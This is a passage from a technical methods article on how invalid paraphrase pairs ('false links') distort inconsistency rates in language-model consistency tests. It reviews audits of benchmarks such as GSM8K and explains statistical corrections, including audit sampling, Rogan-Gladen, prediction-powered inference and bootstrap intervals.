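With h = 10%, a true slope of 2 shrinks to about 1.8, and dividing by 0.9 restores it. Neter and colleagues also assumed that a wrong match is equally likely to be any other record in the file. Scheuren and Winkler doubted that this ever holds in practice, because a misspelled name tends to match a similar name.

This equation has the same structure as the formula for M, with the true slope in place of I and zero in place of D. The two cases differ in that last term because a wrong link contributes nothing to the regression, and so weakens the association, while a wrong pair in a consistency test often adds a failure.

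False links usually lower the measured agreement between answers in both cases. This makes an association harder for the economist to find, but it creates apparent contradictions in the tester's results. Someone used to thinking that linking errors make results too cautious will therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a consistency test.

The direction of the bias depends on the statistic even within record linkage. *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (Briscolini, Di Consiglio and colleagues, 2017) mentions estimating the size of a population from the overlap between two lists. If two lists of 1,000 people share 100 names, the estimated population is 1,000 × 1,000/100, or 10,000. Twenty false matches raise the overlap to 120 and reduce the estimate to about 8,300.

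The studies most similar to a consistency test compare two reports of the same person's earnings, one from a survey and one from tax or social security records. For years, researchers assumed that every link between the two records was correct, and they repeatedly found that low earners overstate their pay in surveys and high earners understate it. When Kapteyn and Ypma (2007), in *Measurement Error and Misclassification*, allowed for some wrong links in Swedish data, the pattern largely disappeared.

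Bollinger, Jenkins and colleagues (2025), in *Errors in survey and administrative data on employment earnings*, repeated the analysis with comparable data from two countries. They estimated that 3.6% of the links in Austria and 2.9% in the UK were wrong, and again found almost no sign of the old pattern. Such small shares can matter because the earnings in the wrongly linked records were so different. In Austria, typical earnings in those records were less than a tenth of typical true earnings. When a tax record like that is linked to someone with an ordinary salary, that person looks like a very low earner who exaggerated their earnings. In the terms used here, f was small but D was very high.

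Wrong links also affected whether the survey or the official records looked more reliable. Many earlier studies had treated the official records as the truth. Bollinger and colleagues found the survey more reliable in both countries. Jenkins and Rios-Avila (2021), in *Reconciling Reports*, found the same for the UK, and also found that mismatched records made the official figures much less reliable. This resembles the reversed ranking of models A and B.

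These studies estimated f by fitting a statistical model to the earnings, not by checking the links, so the estimates are somewhat uncertain. With a simpler model, the estimated UK share was 6.4% instead of 2.9%. But the supposed pattern in survey errors was negligible under both models.

Current methods still make assumptions that would not hold for prompts. *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (Bukke and Slawski, 2025) describes the linked data as a mixture of correct and wrong links, as in the formula for M. Earlier versions of the method required linking errors to be unrelated to the variables under study. The paper relaxes this requirement for cases such as age, which researchers may use both to link records and to explain an outcome. Wording has the same double role in a consistency test, because it affects both whether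 the method links two prompts and whether the model answers them differently. Linking errors and model errors are therefore likely to be related.

Their method also assumes that the two items in a false link are unrelated. Bukke and Slawski say that violations of this assumption tend not to affect their regression estimates, but such violations matter a great deal for an inconsistency rate. False links between prompts are mostly near misses, such as the same question with a different deadline, and a model will often give similar answers to both. A tester who estimated D by pairing prompts at random would compare questions about Mars landings with questions about Senate races, get a value that is probably much too high, and attribute real inconsistencies to false links.

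## What audits of existing test sets have found

How much wrong pairs distort a real test depends on how many there are and how models answer them. Some research teams have studied this by rereading their pairs, or by repeating a test with stricter filters or different paraphrases.

### A stricter filter on mathematics problems

For *Same Question, Different Answers*, a team at the University of Maryland had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four benchmarks. Two contain factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two contain mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). A rewording had to pass three filters:

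- It shared less than 80% of its words with the original.
- GPT-4.1-mini judged that it asked the same thing.
- An NLI classifier gave entailment a probability of at least 0.75 in both directions.

The team then tested 13 models with random sampling switched off. Its main measure, the mismatch rate, is the share of questions where a model's result for the original wording differs from its most common result across the different wordings.

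To check whether bad paraphrases had inflated the mismatch rates, the team repeated the GSM8K test with a second judge that also had to accept each paraphrase. The table shows five of the tested models.

| Tested model | GPT-4.1-mini as the only judge | GPT-5.4-mini must also accept | GPT-5 must also accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 2.67% | 1.98% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 2.18% | 1.35% |
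| Qwen-3 32B | 4.12% | 2.69% | 2.91% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.68% | 12.62% | 13.10% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.34% | 23.14% | 22.53% |
| *Paraphrases per question* | 8.44 | 4.37 | 7.30 |

Adding GPT-5 as a judge cut the inconsistency rate by 36% for GPT-4.1 and 49% for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 4% for Llama-3 8B. The formula for M predicts this pattern, because false alarms make up a larger share of a consistent model's failures. The team's conclusion that its findings do not depend on how strict the filter is seems fair for the weaker models, whose rates barely moved, but less so for the GPT-4.1 models. The original test shows that models are inconsistent, but 3.09% is probably a poor estimate of GPT-4.1's inconsistency.

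These changes rest on few questions. The test used 989 GSM8K problems, so GPT-4.1's rate fell from about 31 mismatches to about 20.

The number of paraphrases also changed, which can alter a majority vote even if every paraphrase is valid. This probably wasn't the main cause of the fall, because GPT-5.4-mini removed almost half of the paraphrases but lowered GPT-4.1's rate by less than GPT-5, which removed far fewer. GPT-5 may also have rejected some valid paraphrases that were difficult for GPT-4.1, and this is harder to rule out.

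### Measures that one bad paraphrase can change

A majority vote limits the effect of a bad paraphrase, since seven good ones will usually outvote it. The Maryland team also counted the questions on which a model's results differed between any two wordings. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, this was 15% of questions, about five times the mismatch rate.

Wrong paraphrases could account for much of that 15%, though not every wrong paraphrase changes a model's result. If the 92.4% agreement between people and the filters on GSM8K covers only accepted pairs, 7.6% of the accepted paraphrases were wrong. With 8.44 paraphrases per question and independent errors, about half of the questions would have at least one wrong paraphrase. Even at the 97.7% agreement reported for the stricter filter, about 16% of questions would.

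The accuracy results also suggest that some paraphrases changed the problem. All 13 models were less accurate on reworded GSM8K problems than on the originals, by 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points. Wrong paraphrases would lower accuracy for strong and weak models alike, because a correct answer to a changed question no longer matches the answer key. If 7.6% of the paraphrases were wrong, they could lower GPT-4.1's accuracy by up to about 6 points, more than the 4.3 points it lost.

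The results on factual questions have a different problem, because the scoring sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Qwen-3 1.7B answered only 1.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly but had a mismatch rate of 21.8%. It must have switched mostly between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer, which is unstable but not contradictory. The scoring also counts two different wrong answers as a match, even though they contradict each other.

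### Changing who writes the paraphrases

The clearest evidence that bad paraphrases can reverse a ranking comes from *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark that generates artificial scientific data and asks models to analyze it. A program writes each question from a template, and three language models then reword it. The researchers read the paraphrases of 50 questions and judged 96% of those by the best paraphraser, GPT-OSS 20B, to be equivalent to the originals, compared with 78% and 62% for the other two models.

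The next table shows how well each model's success on the template questions agreed with its success on the paraphrases, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement).

| Tested model | Paraphrases by GPT-OSS 20B | Paraphrases by Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 0.85 |

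GPT-5.4 looks slightly more consistent than GPT-OSS 20B with the better paraphrases and clearly less consistent with the worse ones. The two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, lost the most agreement. This is what should happen if strong models detect that a question has changed and answer the new one.

The weaker models' agreement did not fall in the same way, perhaps because they often failed both versions, which counts as agreement. Models also tended to be more consistent on paraphrases they had written themselves, which may have helped Gemma and GPT-OSS. The audit covered only 50 questions, so a measured share of 62% is compatible with a true share of about half to three quarters.

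*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* also varied which models wrote and checked the variants. It tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, using six combinations of tested model, generator and validator. One published rate stayed between 4.2% and 6.3% across the six, which might suggest that the choice of paraphraser hardly matters.

But that is the rate at which a model is consistent but wrong. Bad paraphrases have little effect on that rate and a larger effect on the inconsistency rate. Overall, 84.5% of cases were consistent and correct, 5.2% were consistent and wrong, and 10.3% were inconsistent. If worse paraphrases made 5% of the consistent cases inconsistent, the consistent-but-wrong rate would fall only from 5.2% to 5.0%, while the inconsistency rate would rise from 10.3% to 14.8%.

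A single bad variant can have this effect. The study compares the original with three variants and counts a case as consistent if it scores at least 0.8. On a multiple-choice question, one different answer out of four lowers the score to 0.59.

The validators passed 98.8% of the variants. Without human labels, that figure could reflect either very good variants or lenient validators. Comparing the inconsistency rate across the six combinations of generator and validator would show whether the choice of combination affects the rate, but not which variants were valid.

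### Invalid inputs and wrongly compared answers

Cho and colleagues separated false alarms caused by bad pairs from those caused by badly compared answers. They applied 36 rules for changing a text, such as adding typos or replacing words with synonyms, to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, NLI, judging sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things. GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 failed 18% of the 561,267 tests.

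The researchers picked three failures at random from each combination of model, task and rule, and read them. The paper gives the total as 967 in some places and 937 in others. About 62% of these failures were real faults.

Invalid inputs were the most common cause of the false alarms. Usually, the rule had either changed the text so much that a different answer was reasonable, or changed it too little when the answer was supposed to change. In one example, a rule for adding misspellings turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?"

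Other false alarms involved valid inputs. In question answering, a program compared answers by embedding similarity, and 31% of the false alarms arose because it failed to match replies such as "unknown" with others that meant the same. In the relation task, 24% arose because several answers were correct. For example, Charles II was both the son of Charles I and his successor. Better paraphrases would not have prevented either kind of error, so a tester who blamed every false alarm on false links would overestimate their number.

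Multiplying the 18% failure rate by 62% also wouldn't give the rate of real faults, because the researchers read the same number of failures for each combination, however many it had produced. Suppose one combination produces 800 failures, of which 10% are false alarms, and another produces 50, of which 70% are false alarms. Reading equal numbers from each gives a false-alarm rate of 40%, but the true rate across all 850 failures is under 14%.

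Differences that large are realistic. *LLMORPH* (2026), a later paper on the same tool, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and the task. Those extremes are uncertain because the researchers read only about nine failures for each rule and task. If 20% of a rule's failures were false alarms, a random sample of nine would contain none about 13% of the time. The audit by Romanou and colleagues also found an uneven pattern, with all the damaged questions coming from two benchmarks and two types of change.

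### Repeating a test does not expose a bad pair

Cho and colleagues also ran the failed tests nine more times. Among the failures they had read, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed in all ten runs. These figures measure how reliably a failure repeats, not the false-alarm rate.

Among the false alarms, tests with invalid inputs failed all ten runs 46% of the time, while those with wrongly compared answers did so at most 11% of the time. A comparison error can disappear when the model words its answer differently, but a question whose meaning has changed will keep getting a different answer.

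Repeated runs are a poor way to remove false links. If the researchers had kept only the failures that occurred in all ten runs, about 40% would have been false alarms, compared with 38% before filtering. Most of these false alarms would have come from invalid inputs.

### Other audits that found invalid pairs

*AEON* (2022) already reported high rates of invalid pairs among test cases that earlier tools had produced for testing language software. Human annotators found that 71% of the cases did not preserve the original meaning, and that 44% were false alarms because the correct label had changed. The gap suggests that a change in meaning often leaves the correct label the same, especially when there are only a few labels.

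Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, show how much filtering test variants can change the result. They tested small models that classify film reviews, news stories and software issues. One method created variants by deleting the word that most influenced the model's verdict. On film reviews, one model, DistilBERT, changed its verdict for 17.57% of these variants. After they filtered the variants for meaning and fluency, the rate was 1.71%.

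Much of that fall is probably justified, because if the deleted word is "superb", the remaining text may no longer show what the reviewer thought. But the filter also let some bad variants through. One printed example changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective." This variant's NLI score was 0.65, far above the threshold of 0.08, even though a switch from positive to negative would be reasonable.

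An easier way to find bad pairs is to look for those that nearly every model fails. *FormInv* used this method, with a panel of four models and a two-thirds majority, to find the four wrong paraphrases in MathCheck. The method works well when every model can easily detect a change in meaning, but it misses changes that only the best model detects, which are the ones most likely to make that model look inconsistent. It can also flag valid pairs that expose a weakness shared by all the models, and removing those would make every model look better than it is.

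FormInv flagged 11 items in its own data. After removing them, the researchers still found that paraphrase quality explained about 16% of GPT-4o's failures and a larger share of the DeepSeek and Claude models' failures. The cleaned test was therefore still harder on some models than on others.

### Checks that cannot establish validity

Some studies support the quality of their paraphrases with evidence that would look the same if the paraphrases were bad. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. On average, the 34 models they tested gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

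As evidence that their paraphrases are sound, Lunardi and colleagues cite the fact that models gave more distinct answers when given more paraphrases. But the number of distinct answers can never fall as answers are added, and a paraphrase that changed the question would raise it too. They also found that average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the last paraphrase, which would be true whether the two sets were equally good or equally bad. They plan to check the paraphrases manually, and until someone does, nobody can tell how much of the 15–30% is inconsistency.

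*JudgeSense* (2026) is more careful about what its checks establish. It tests whether rewording the grading instructions changes the verdicts of models that grade text. A program checks that no instruction asks the opposite question and no paired instructions are nearly identical. Language models also approved every pair, but the researchers disregard that result as circular because the models had consulted the code that generated the pairs and the equivalence tests.

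All 880 items in JudgeSense come from 40 pairs of instructions, so one pair wrongly labeled equivalent would affect about 22 items. A person could read all 40 pairs in an afternoon, and the researchers print them in full so that others can check them. They leave open whether a model interprets "factually correct" and "accurate" the same way.

Reading a small sample is better than relying on circular evidence, but it can easily miss errors. For *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), annotators read 20 paraphrases in each language and found one failure in English. The question asked for two terms used to describe weather. The paraphrase turned the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" into "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows", which is not a pair of terms. If 5% of paraphrases are wrong, a sample of 20 will contain no errors 36% of the time.

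Yu and colleagues checked more pairs and gave their annotators a clearer rule. At least three graduate students judged each of 500 pairs and rejected any paraphrase that changed a key entity, relation or condition. The students saw only the questions, so the models' answers could not influence them. The students broadly agreed with the language-model judges.

### Valid pairs that cannot fail

*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an audit of 400 paraphrases, two for each of 200 questions. Only 13 paraphrases contained different numbers from the original question, and all 13 still expressed the same quantities, such as "10 years" for "a decade". Six paraphrases broke off mid-sentence.

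The bigger problem was that the model wrote the same rewording twice for 138 of the 200 questions, so two apparent tests were really one. Another eight GSM8K questions had byte-identical rewordings. With random sampling switched off, the tested model gave identical answers to identical prompts, so it could not fail these tests.

Those eight made up 16% of the 50 GSM8K questions. One version of the Qwen3 model was consistent 79.0% of the time on the other 42. Adding the eight raises its score to 82.4%, so the measured inconsistency falls from 21.0% to 17.6% even with no false links. The Maryland team's limit on shared words guards against inflating the score this way.

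### How many true pairs were lost

Most of these audits cover only pairs that a filter accepted or tests that a model failed, so they cannot show how many logical links were missed. Three teams also had people read rejected pairs.

| Study | Rejected pairs that people read | Pairs they judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Besenk | 108 | 66 (61%) |
| Zinkovich and colleagues | 100 | 4 (4%) |
| Alkaeed and colleagues | 23 | 8 (35%) |

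The results vary so much partly because the teams used different standards. Chen and Besenk's annotators judged whether a variant kept the same label. Replacing "superb" with "good" keeps a review positive but changes its meaning, so a test of strict equivalence should reject that pair. Zinkovich and colleagues required the same meaning and even the same capitalization. The judge had given their 100 pairs a 3 or 4, and acceptance required a 5.

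In Chen and Besenk's sample, the NLI filter rejected 66 of 245 valid variants (27%), although the threshold was only 0.08. The Maryland team required 0.75, so it could have lost a larger share of valid variants, though it used a different classifier and different texts.

The Maryland team's figures give a rough minimum for how many valid paraphrases its second judge removed. If 7.6% of the original 8.44 paraphrases per question were wrong, about 7.8 were valid. GPT-5.4-mini left only 4.37 paraphrases, so it removed at least 44% of the valid ones. GPT-5 left 7.30, so it removed at least 6%. Neither percentage includes the valid paraphrases that the original filters had already rejected.

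Finding the true inconsistency rate requires testing the model on the valid pairs that a filter rejected, as well as counting them. If a model failed 2% of the 179 valid variants that Chen and Besenk's filter kept and 10% of the 66 that it rejected, its inconsistency rate on all 245 would be 4.2%, about twice the rate on the kept variants.

Auditing a filter can't show how many wordings the paraphraser missed. The Maryland team acknowledges that real users phrase questions in more varied ways than its paraphrases do, so it calls its rates conservative lower bounds. But missing wordings aren't the only source of error, and false links can raise the rate. Adding a stricter judge lowered GPT-4.1's rate by more than a third, so the original 3.09% can't be treated as a lower bound.

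## Correcting the rate and reporting its uncertainty

A tester can estimate the true inconsistency rate by having people check which pairs are valid, meaning that the recorded relation holds. They need to read some of the pairs the model passed as well as those it failed, but not every pair.

### Estimating the true rate from an audit sample

The earlier test of 2,000 pairs had 98 failed checks and 1,902 passed ones. Suppose auditors read all 98 failures and find that 38 of the pairs are valid. They also read a random 200 of the passes and find 4 invalid pairs, so about 98% of the passes are valid. The estimate divides the valid failures by all the valid pairs:

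I ≈ 38 / (38 + 1,902 × 0.98) ≈ 2.0%

The measured rate was 4.9%. The same audit can be used to estimate f and D, the other two quantities in the formula for M. The 60 invalid failures and about 38 invalid passes make about 98 false links, so f is about 4.9%. The test also has 98 failures, but this is a coincidence. The model failed 60 of the roughly 98 false links, so D is about 61%.

Each audited pass represents about 9.5 passes, while each audited failure represents only itself. A tester who ignored this would report a false-link rate of 21%, from 64 of the 298 audited pairs. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, shows the same effect. Its reviewers rechecked 90 of 1,400 labels, taking more from categories where they expected problems, and found two errors, which is 2.2% of the sample but only 0.85% of the 1,400 after weighting.

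### Why the audit must include passes

Auditing only the failures shows how many of them are real, but not how many pairs are valid, and the corrected rate needs both numbers. This hardly matters in the example, because few passes are invalid. It matters much more when false links are common. Li and colleagues, for instance, checked reworded robot commands and found that 32% changed the task. Suppose 32% of 2,000 pairs are false links, and a model fails 10% of the valid pairs and 20% of the false links. If a tester discards only the invalid failures, 136 failures remain in 1,872 pairs. That gives a rate of 7.3% instead of 10%, because the other 512 false links are still counted as successes.

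Reading the passes also reveals equivalent pairs that someone recorded as one-way entailments, and the tester has to score those again in both directions.

A correction factor from an audit of one model's failures applies only to that model. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) multiplies automated counts by a single factor of 0.415, taken from a human audit of 1,000 publications. In the earlier ranking example, 39% of model A's failures and 74% of model B's are real, so applying A's factor to B would remove almost half of B's real inconsistencies from the count. But the auditors' labels are about the prompts, so a tester can reuse them for every model. A sensible plan is to audit every pair that at least one model failed, plus a random sample of the rest.

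As in the original labeling, auditors must not see the model's answers. If they knew which pairs had failed and wrongly rejected 10 of the 38 valid ones, the estimate would fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. Shuffling failures and passes together hides the outcome of each pair, but an audit of failures alone cannot hide it. The CyberGym reviewers likewise did not see the earlier labels or reports.

### An interval from resampled source questions

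The audit of passes adds very little uncertainty here. With 4 invalid pairs in 200, the true share of invalid pairs among passes could plausibly be from 0.5% to 5%, but the estimate of I stays between 2.0% and 2.1% across that range. The number of failures matters more, since 38 failures among about 1,900 valid pairs would give a 95% interval of roughly 1.4% to 2.6% if the pairs were independent.

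Pairs are rarely independent, because a tester usually makes several from each source question, and a model that is confused by a question may fail many of its rewordings. The bootstrap allows for this by resampling whole questions. If the 2,000 pairs came from 250 source questions, the steps would be:

1. Draw 250 source questions at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
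2. Take all the pairs from each drawn question, with the model's answers and any audit labels.
3. Recalculate I, including the share of passes that are valid.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

With eight pairs per question and a correlation of 0.3 between their outcomes, the variance is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1 times as large, and the interval widens to about 0.9% to 3.1%. To compare two models, the tester should use the same draws for both and calculate the difference each time.

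When the audit samples some groups at higher rates than others, the resampling should preserve the groups and their weights. *Dear Algo* (2026) resamples users this way in its audit of the automatic judge in a search and recommendation system.

The bootstrap fails when the audit finds no errors, because every resample also contains none. A simple substitute is the rule of three: if a sample of n contains no errors, the true rate is probably below 3/n. For 200 passes without an invalid pair, the limit is 1.5%. The CyberGym audit used this rule for a group of labels with no observed errors, and the limit was still 7.5%.

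Measuring an error rate precisely can take many checks. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), about 8% of 30,908 image labels were wrong, and the paper's two methods typically needed about 1,400 and 1,500 checks to estimate that share to within two percentage points. Both methods let the auditor look at the results after every check and stop once the margin is small enough, which requires extra checks. A random sample of a size fixed in advance would need about 730. A two-point margin would be too wide to be useful for an inconsistency rate of 2%, but it is more than narrow enough for the share of valid passes.

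### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for imperfect medical tests in 1978. It estimates how many people have a disease from how many test positive. Let p be the share who test positive, q₁ the test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and q₀ its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). The true share θ is then

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

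The formula requires a test that does better than chance, so that the denominator is positive. It also assumes that q₀ and q₁ are the same in the group where researchers measured them as in the group whose rate they want to correct, and that the labels used to measure them are right.

A failed check can be treated as a positive test for inconsistency. In the 2,000-pair example, all 38 real inconsistencies fail the check, so the sensitivity is 1. Of the other 1,962 pairs, 1,902 pass, so the specificity is about 0.969. The formula then gives a corrected rate of 1.9%, which is 38 out of 2,000.

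The formula corrects the number of positives but not the total, because in medicine a healthy person still belongs in the population. In a consistency test, false links should be excluded from the total too. Dividing the formula's result by the share of true links, 1 − f, does this and gives the correct 2.0%. Omitting this step makes little difference here, but in the example with 32% false links, the formula would give 6.8% instead of 10%.

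Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) use the correction in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* to estimate how often two reviewers of the same scientific paper make the same criticism. They had 65,704 pairs of criticisms, too many to read by hand, so GPT-5.4 judged whether each pair was similar. The correction fits here because every pair belongs in the total whether or not it is similar, and the only uncertainty is whether GPT-5.4 labeled it correctly.

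On 164 pairs that people had labeled, the judge's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity was 0.968. After correction, 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers were similar, compared with 3.4% of pairs from two human reviewers. These figures imply that the judge originally labeled about 20.7% and 6.1% as similar. The correction barely changes the first rate but cuts the second by almost half, because false positives make up a larger share of the pairs labeled similar when real matches are rare.

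The low figures are sensitive to how often the judge wrongly accepts dissimilar pairs. The published rates imply that it did so for 3 of 94 pairs, or 3.2%. If the true rate were 6%, the corrected share for human reviewers would be close to zero. Kim and colleagues include this uncertainty in their bootstrap, and their interval for pairs of one human and one AI reviewer runs from 0.3% to 9.0%. The large difference between AI and human pairs is much more reliable, provided that the judge is about equally accurate on both.

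A version of the same formula can correct for the auditors' mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives it for audits that sample several groups separately. Suppose auditors accept 99% of valid pairs but also 20% of invalid ones, a rate that planted invalid pairs can help estimate. Then only about 23 of the 38 failures they accepted are valid, and the estimate of I falls from 2.0% to 1.2%. The paper assumes that auditors are equally accurate in every group. That is doubtful for prompts, because people may overlook the same changes in meaning that a model does.

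### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a judge's verdicts on all the items with human labels on a random sample of them. It subtracts the human average from the judge's average on the sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the rest.

Suppose an equivalence judge accepts 95% of the unaudited passes. On the 200 audited passes, it accepts 94% and people accept 98%. The judge is 4 points too strict, so the PPI estimate is 95% plus 4 points, or 99%. PPI++, a refinement, starts from the 98% human acceptance rate and adds only part of the one-point difference between the judge's two acceptance rates. That part is smaller when the judge's verdicts are less predictive of the human labels. To estimate I, the tester corrects the numbers of valid failures and valid passes separately and then divides.

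PPI needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity, so it avoids the small denominator that makes the Rogan-Gladen formula unstable. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples and an imperfect judge, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen. In their simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

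They also tested both methods on people's preferences between chatbot answers, using 10% of the human labels. Rogan-Gladen's 90% intervals averaged 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is nearly useless for a share that must lie between 0 and 1. PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. But the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so these weak judges seem to have added no precision.

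Comparing two models is harder. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The table shows the estimates when Mistral Large judged the answers.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts without correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
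| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than the other model's, so applying one set of error rates to both models increased the error. PPI++ ranked the two models correctly but overestimated the gap between them, and its interval did not contain the true value.

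Using one model's D for another creates the same danger in a consistency test. People can avoid this by labeling the pairs once and counting each model's failures on them directly. When there are only 98 failures, people should read them all. PPI is more useful for a test like the one by Cho and colleagues, which produced about 100,000 failures, but only if the judge is good.

### Weighting pairs by the probability of a true link

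Statisticians who analyze linked records often keep doubtful links but give them less weight. *Optimal Estimating Equation for Logistic Regression with Linked Data* (Tsui, Dasylva and Chu, 2017) refines a method of this kind. A reviewed link gets full weight if it is correct and no weight if it is wrong. Every other link is weighted in proportion to its probability of being correct, which the method estimates from the reviewed sample.

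For a consistency test, the corrected rate is the total weight of the failures divided by the total weight of all pairs. The weights must depend on whether the pair failed. If every pair in the example has the same weight, 0.95 (the overall share of true links), the weights cancel and the rate stays at 4.9%. If failures have a weight of 0.39 and passes a weight of 0.98, the rate is 2.0%, the same as the audit estimate.

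The weights can also depend on the type of question, the judge's score or the amount of rewording. This helps when false links are concentrated in one part of the test, such as forecasting questions with long criteria. An audit is still necessary, because a match score calculated from the prompts alone is the same whether the model passes or fails.

Some methods need no manual review. Bukke and Slawski estimate the probabilities from the linked data, but near-miss prompts violate their assumptions. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) estimates linkage accuracy from the number of links each record receives. That could give a rough value for f, but not how often a model fails the false links.

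Tam, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On linkage bias-correction for estimators using iterated bootstraps*, estimate the bias from linking errors by resampling, subtract it, and repeat. They also provide a test for when to stop, because further rounds can add variance without removing more bias. Resampling the pairs of a consistency test would not be enough to find the bias in M, since each resample would contain about the same share of false links as the original. Estimating that bias also requires separate information about which links are false.

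### Separating random variation from inconsistency

An audit doesn't remove failures that happen only because a model's answers vary from run to run. Averaging several answers to each wording helps, but the averages will still differ slightly by chance, and squaring the difference or taking its absolute value turns that noise into apparent inconsistency.

Caspar Oesterheld uses an estimator that removes this bias. The tester asks for n answers to each wording, giving samples X and Y with averages X̄ and Ȳ, and calculates

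(X̄ − Ȳ)² − (Var X + Var Y)/n

The second term is the average amount that chance adds to the squared difference. The tester estimates the two variances from the samples, so each wording needs at least two answers. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) gives the full derivation. The paper uses the squared difference because its authors know of no unbiased estimator for the plain distance between the two averages.

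Suppose a model gives five forecasts for each of two wordings, with averages of 0.40 and 0.50 and a variance of 0.01 among the forecasts for each wording. The squared difference between the averages is 0.010. Chance would contribute 0.004 of that on average, leaving 0.006, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.08. If the averages were 0.48 and 0.51, the result would be −0.003. The tester should keep this negative value when averaging over pairs, even though a true squared difference can't be negative, because replacing it with zero would bring back the upward bias.

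For yes/no answers, the quantity is the squared difference between the rates at which the model says yes to each wording. If a model says yes 90% of the time to one wording and 60% to the other, two answers to different wordings disagree 42% of the time. Two answers to the same wording disagree 18% of the time for the first wording and 48% for the second, an average of 33%. The difference between 42% and 33% is 9 percentage points, or 0.09, which equals (0.9 − 0.6)².

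Oesterheld applied the estimator to models that score written critiques on conceptual topics such as philosophy. Models wrote 398 slightly reworded critiques, Oesterheld approved each one by hand, and the tested models scored every wording 20 to 40 times. Dividing the estimate by the variance of a model's scores over the whole dataset prevents a model that gives everything the same score from looking perfectly consistent. Oesterheld notes that the division also rewards models for giving extreme scores.

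Across 32 models, the less accurate ones tended to be less consistent, with a correlation of 0.38. Including one extremely inconsistent model that Oesterheld had left out reduces the correlation to 0.19, so the evidence for a relationship between consistency and competence is weak. The measurement method is sounder than that evidence. Approving the links between prompts by hand matters as much as the formula, because the estimator subtracts noise but does not remove the real difference between averages that a false link produces.

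An easier check is to rerun unchanged prompts. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), models scored a robot's progress on a task. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.09 when the same model saw the same instruction ten times, and 0.52 across paraphrases. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of the spread across paraphrases, though bad paraphrases could explain more of it.

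Small differences need a formal test. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that changing a patient's gender altered a model's medical answers in 14.9% of cases, while merely paraphrasing a sentence altered them in 14.1%. Their bootstrap draws a set of prompts and calculates both rates on it, so that hard prompts affect both equally. A consistency tester can use the same procedure to compare rewordings with reruns.

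### Sampling the rejected pairs

None of these corrections restores missed links. In the earlier example, a filter kept 820 of 1,000 true pairs, and the model failed 100 of them. Even if the tester knew that 180 true pairs were missing, the true rate could be from 10%, if the model failed none of them, to 28%, if it failed them all. Giving more weight to the retained pairs with unusual wording helps only if the model fails the missing pairs of that kind as often as the retained ones, and the tester cannot tell from the retained pairs whether it does.

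The tester therefore has to go back to the rejected candidates. Suppose the filter rejected 2,000, and people read a random 400 and find 36 valid pairs. The tester runs the model on those 36, and it fails 20. Each sampled pair stands for five, so the rejected pool contains about 180 valid pairs and 100 failures. Adding the retained pairs gives

I ≈ (100 + 100) / (820 + 180) = 20%

The filtered test gave a rate of 12%. The correction depends on only 20 observed failures, so uncertainty from sampling the rejected pairs alone gives the corrected rate an interval of about 17% to 23%.

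Sampling more heavily where valid pairs are likely makes better use of the readers' time. Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, divide candidate pairs into ten bands by their estimated match probability and sample from every band, including the lowest. For a group of N pairs with an expected share p of matches, the sample size needed for a margin of error w is

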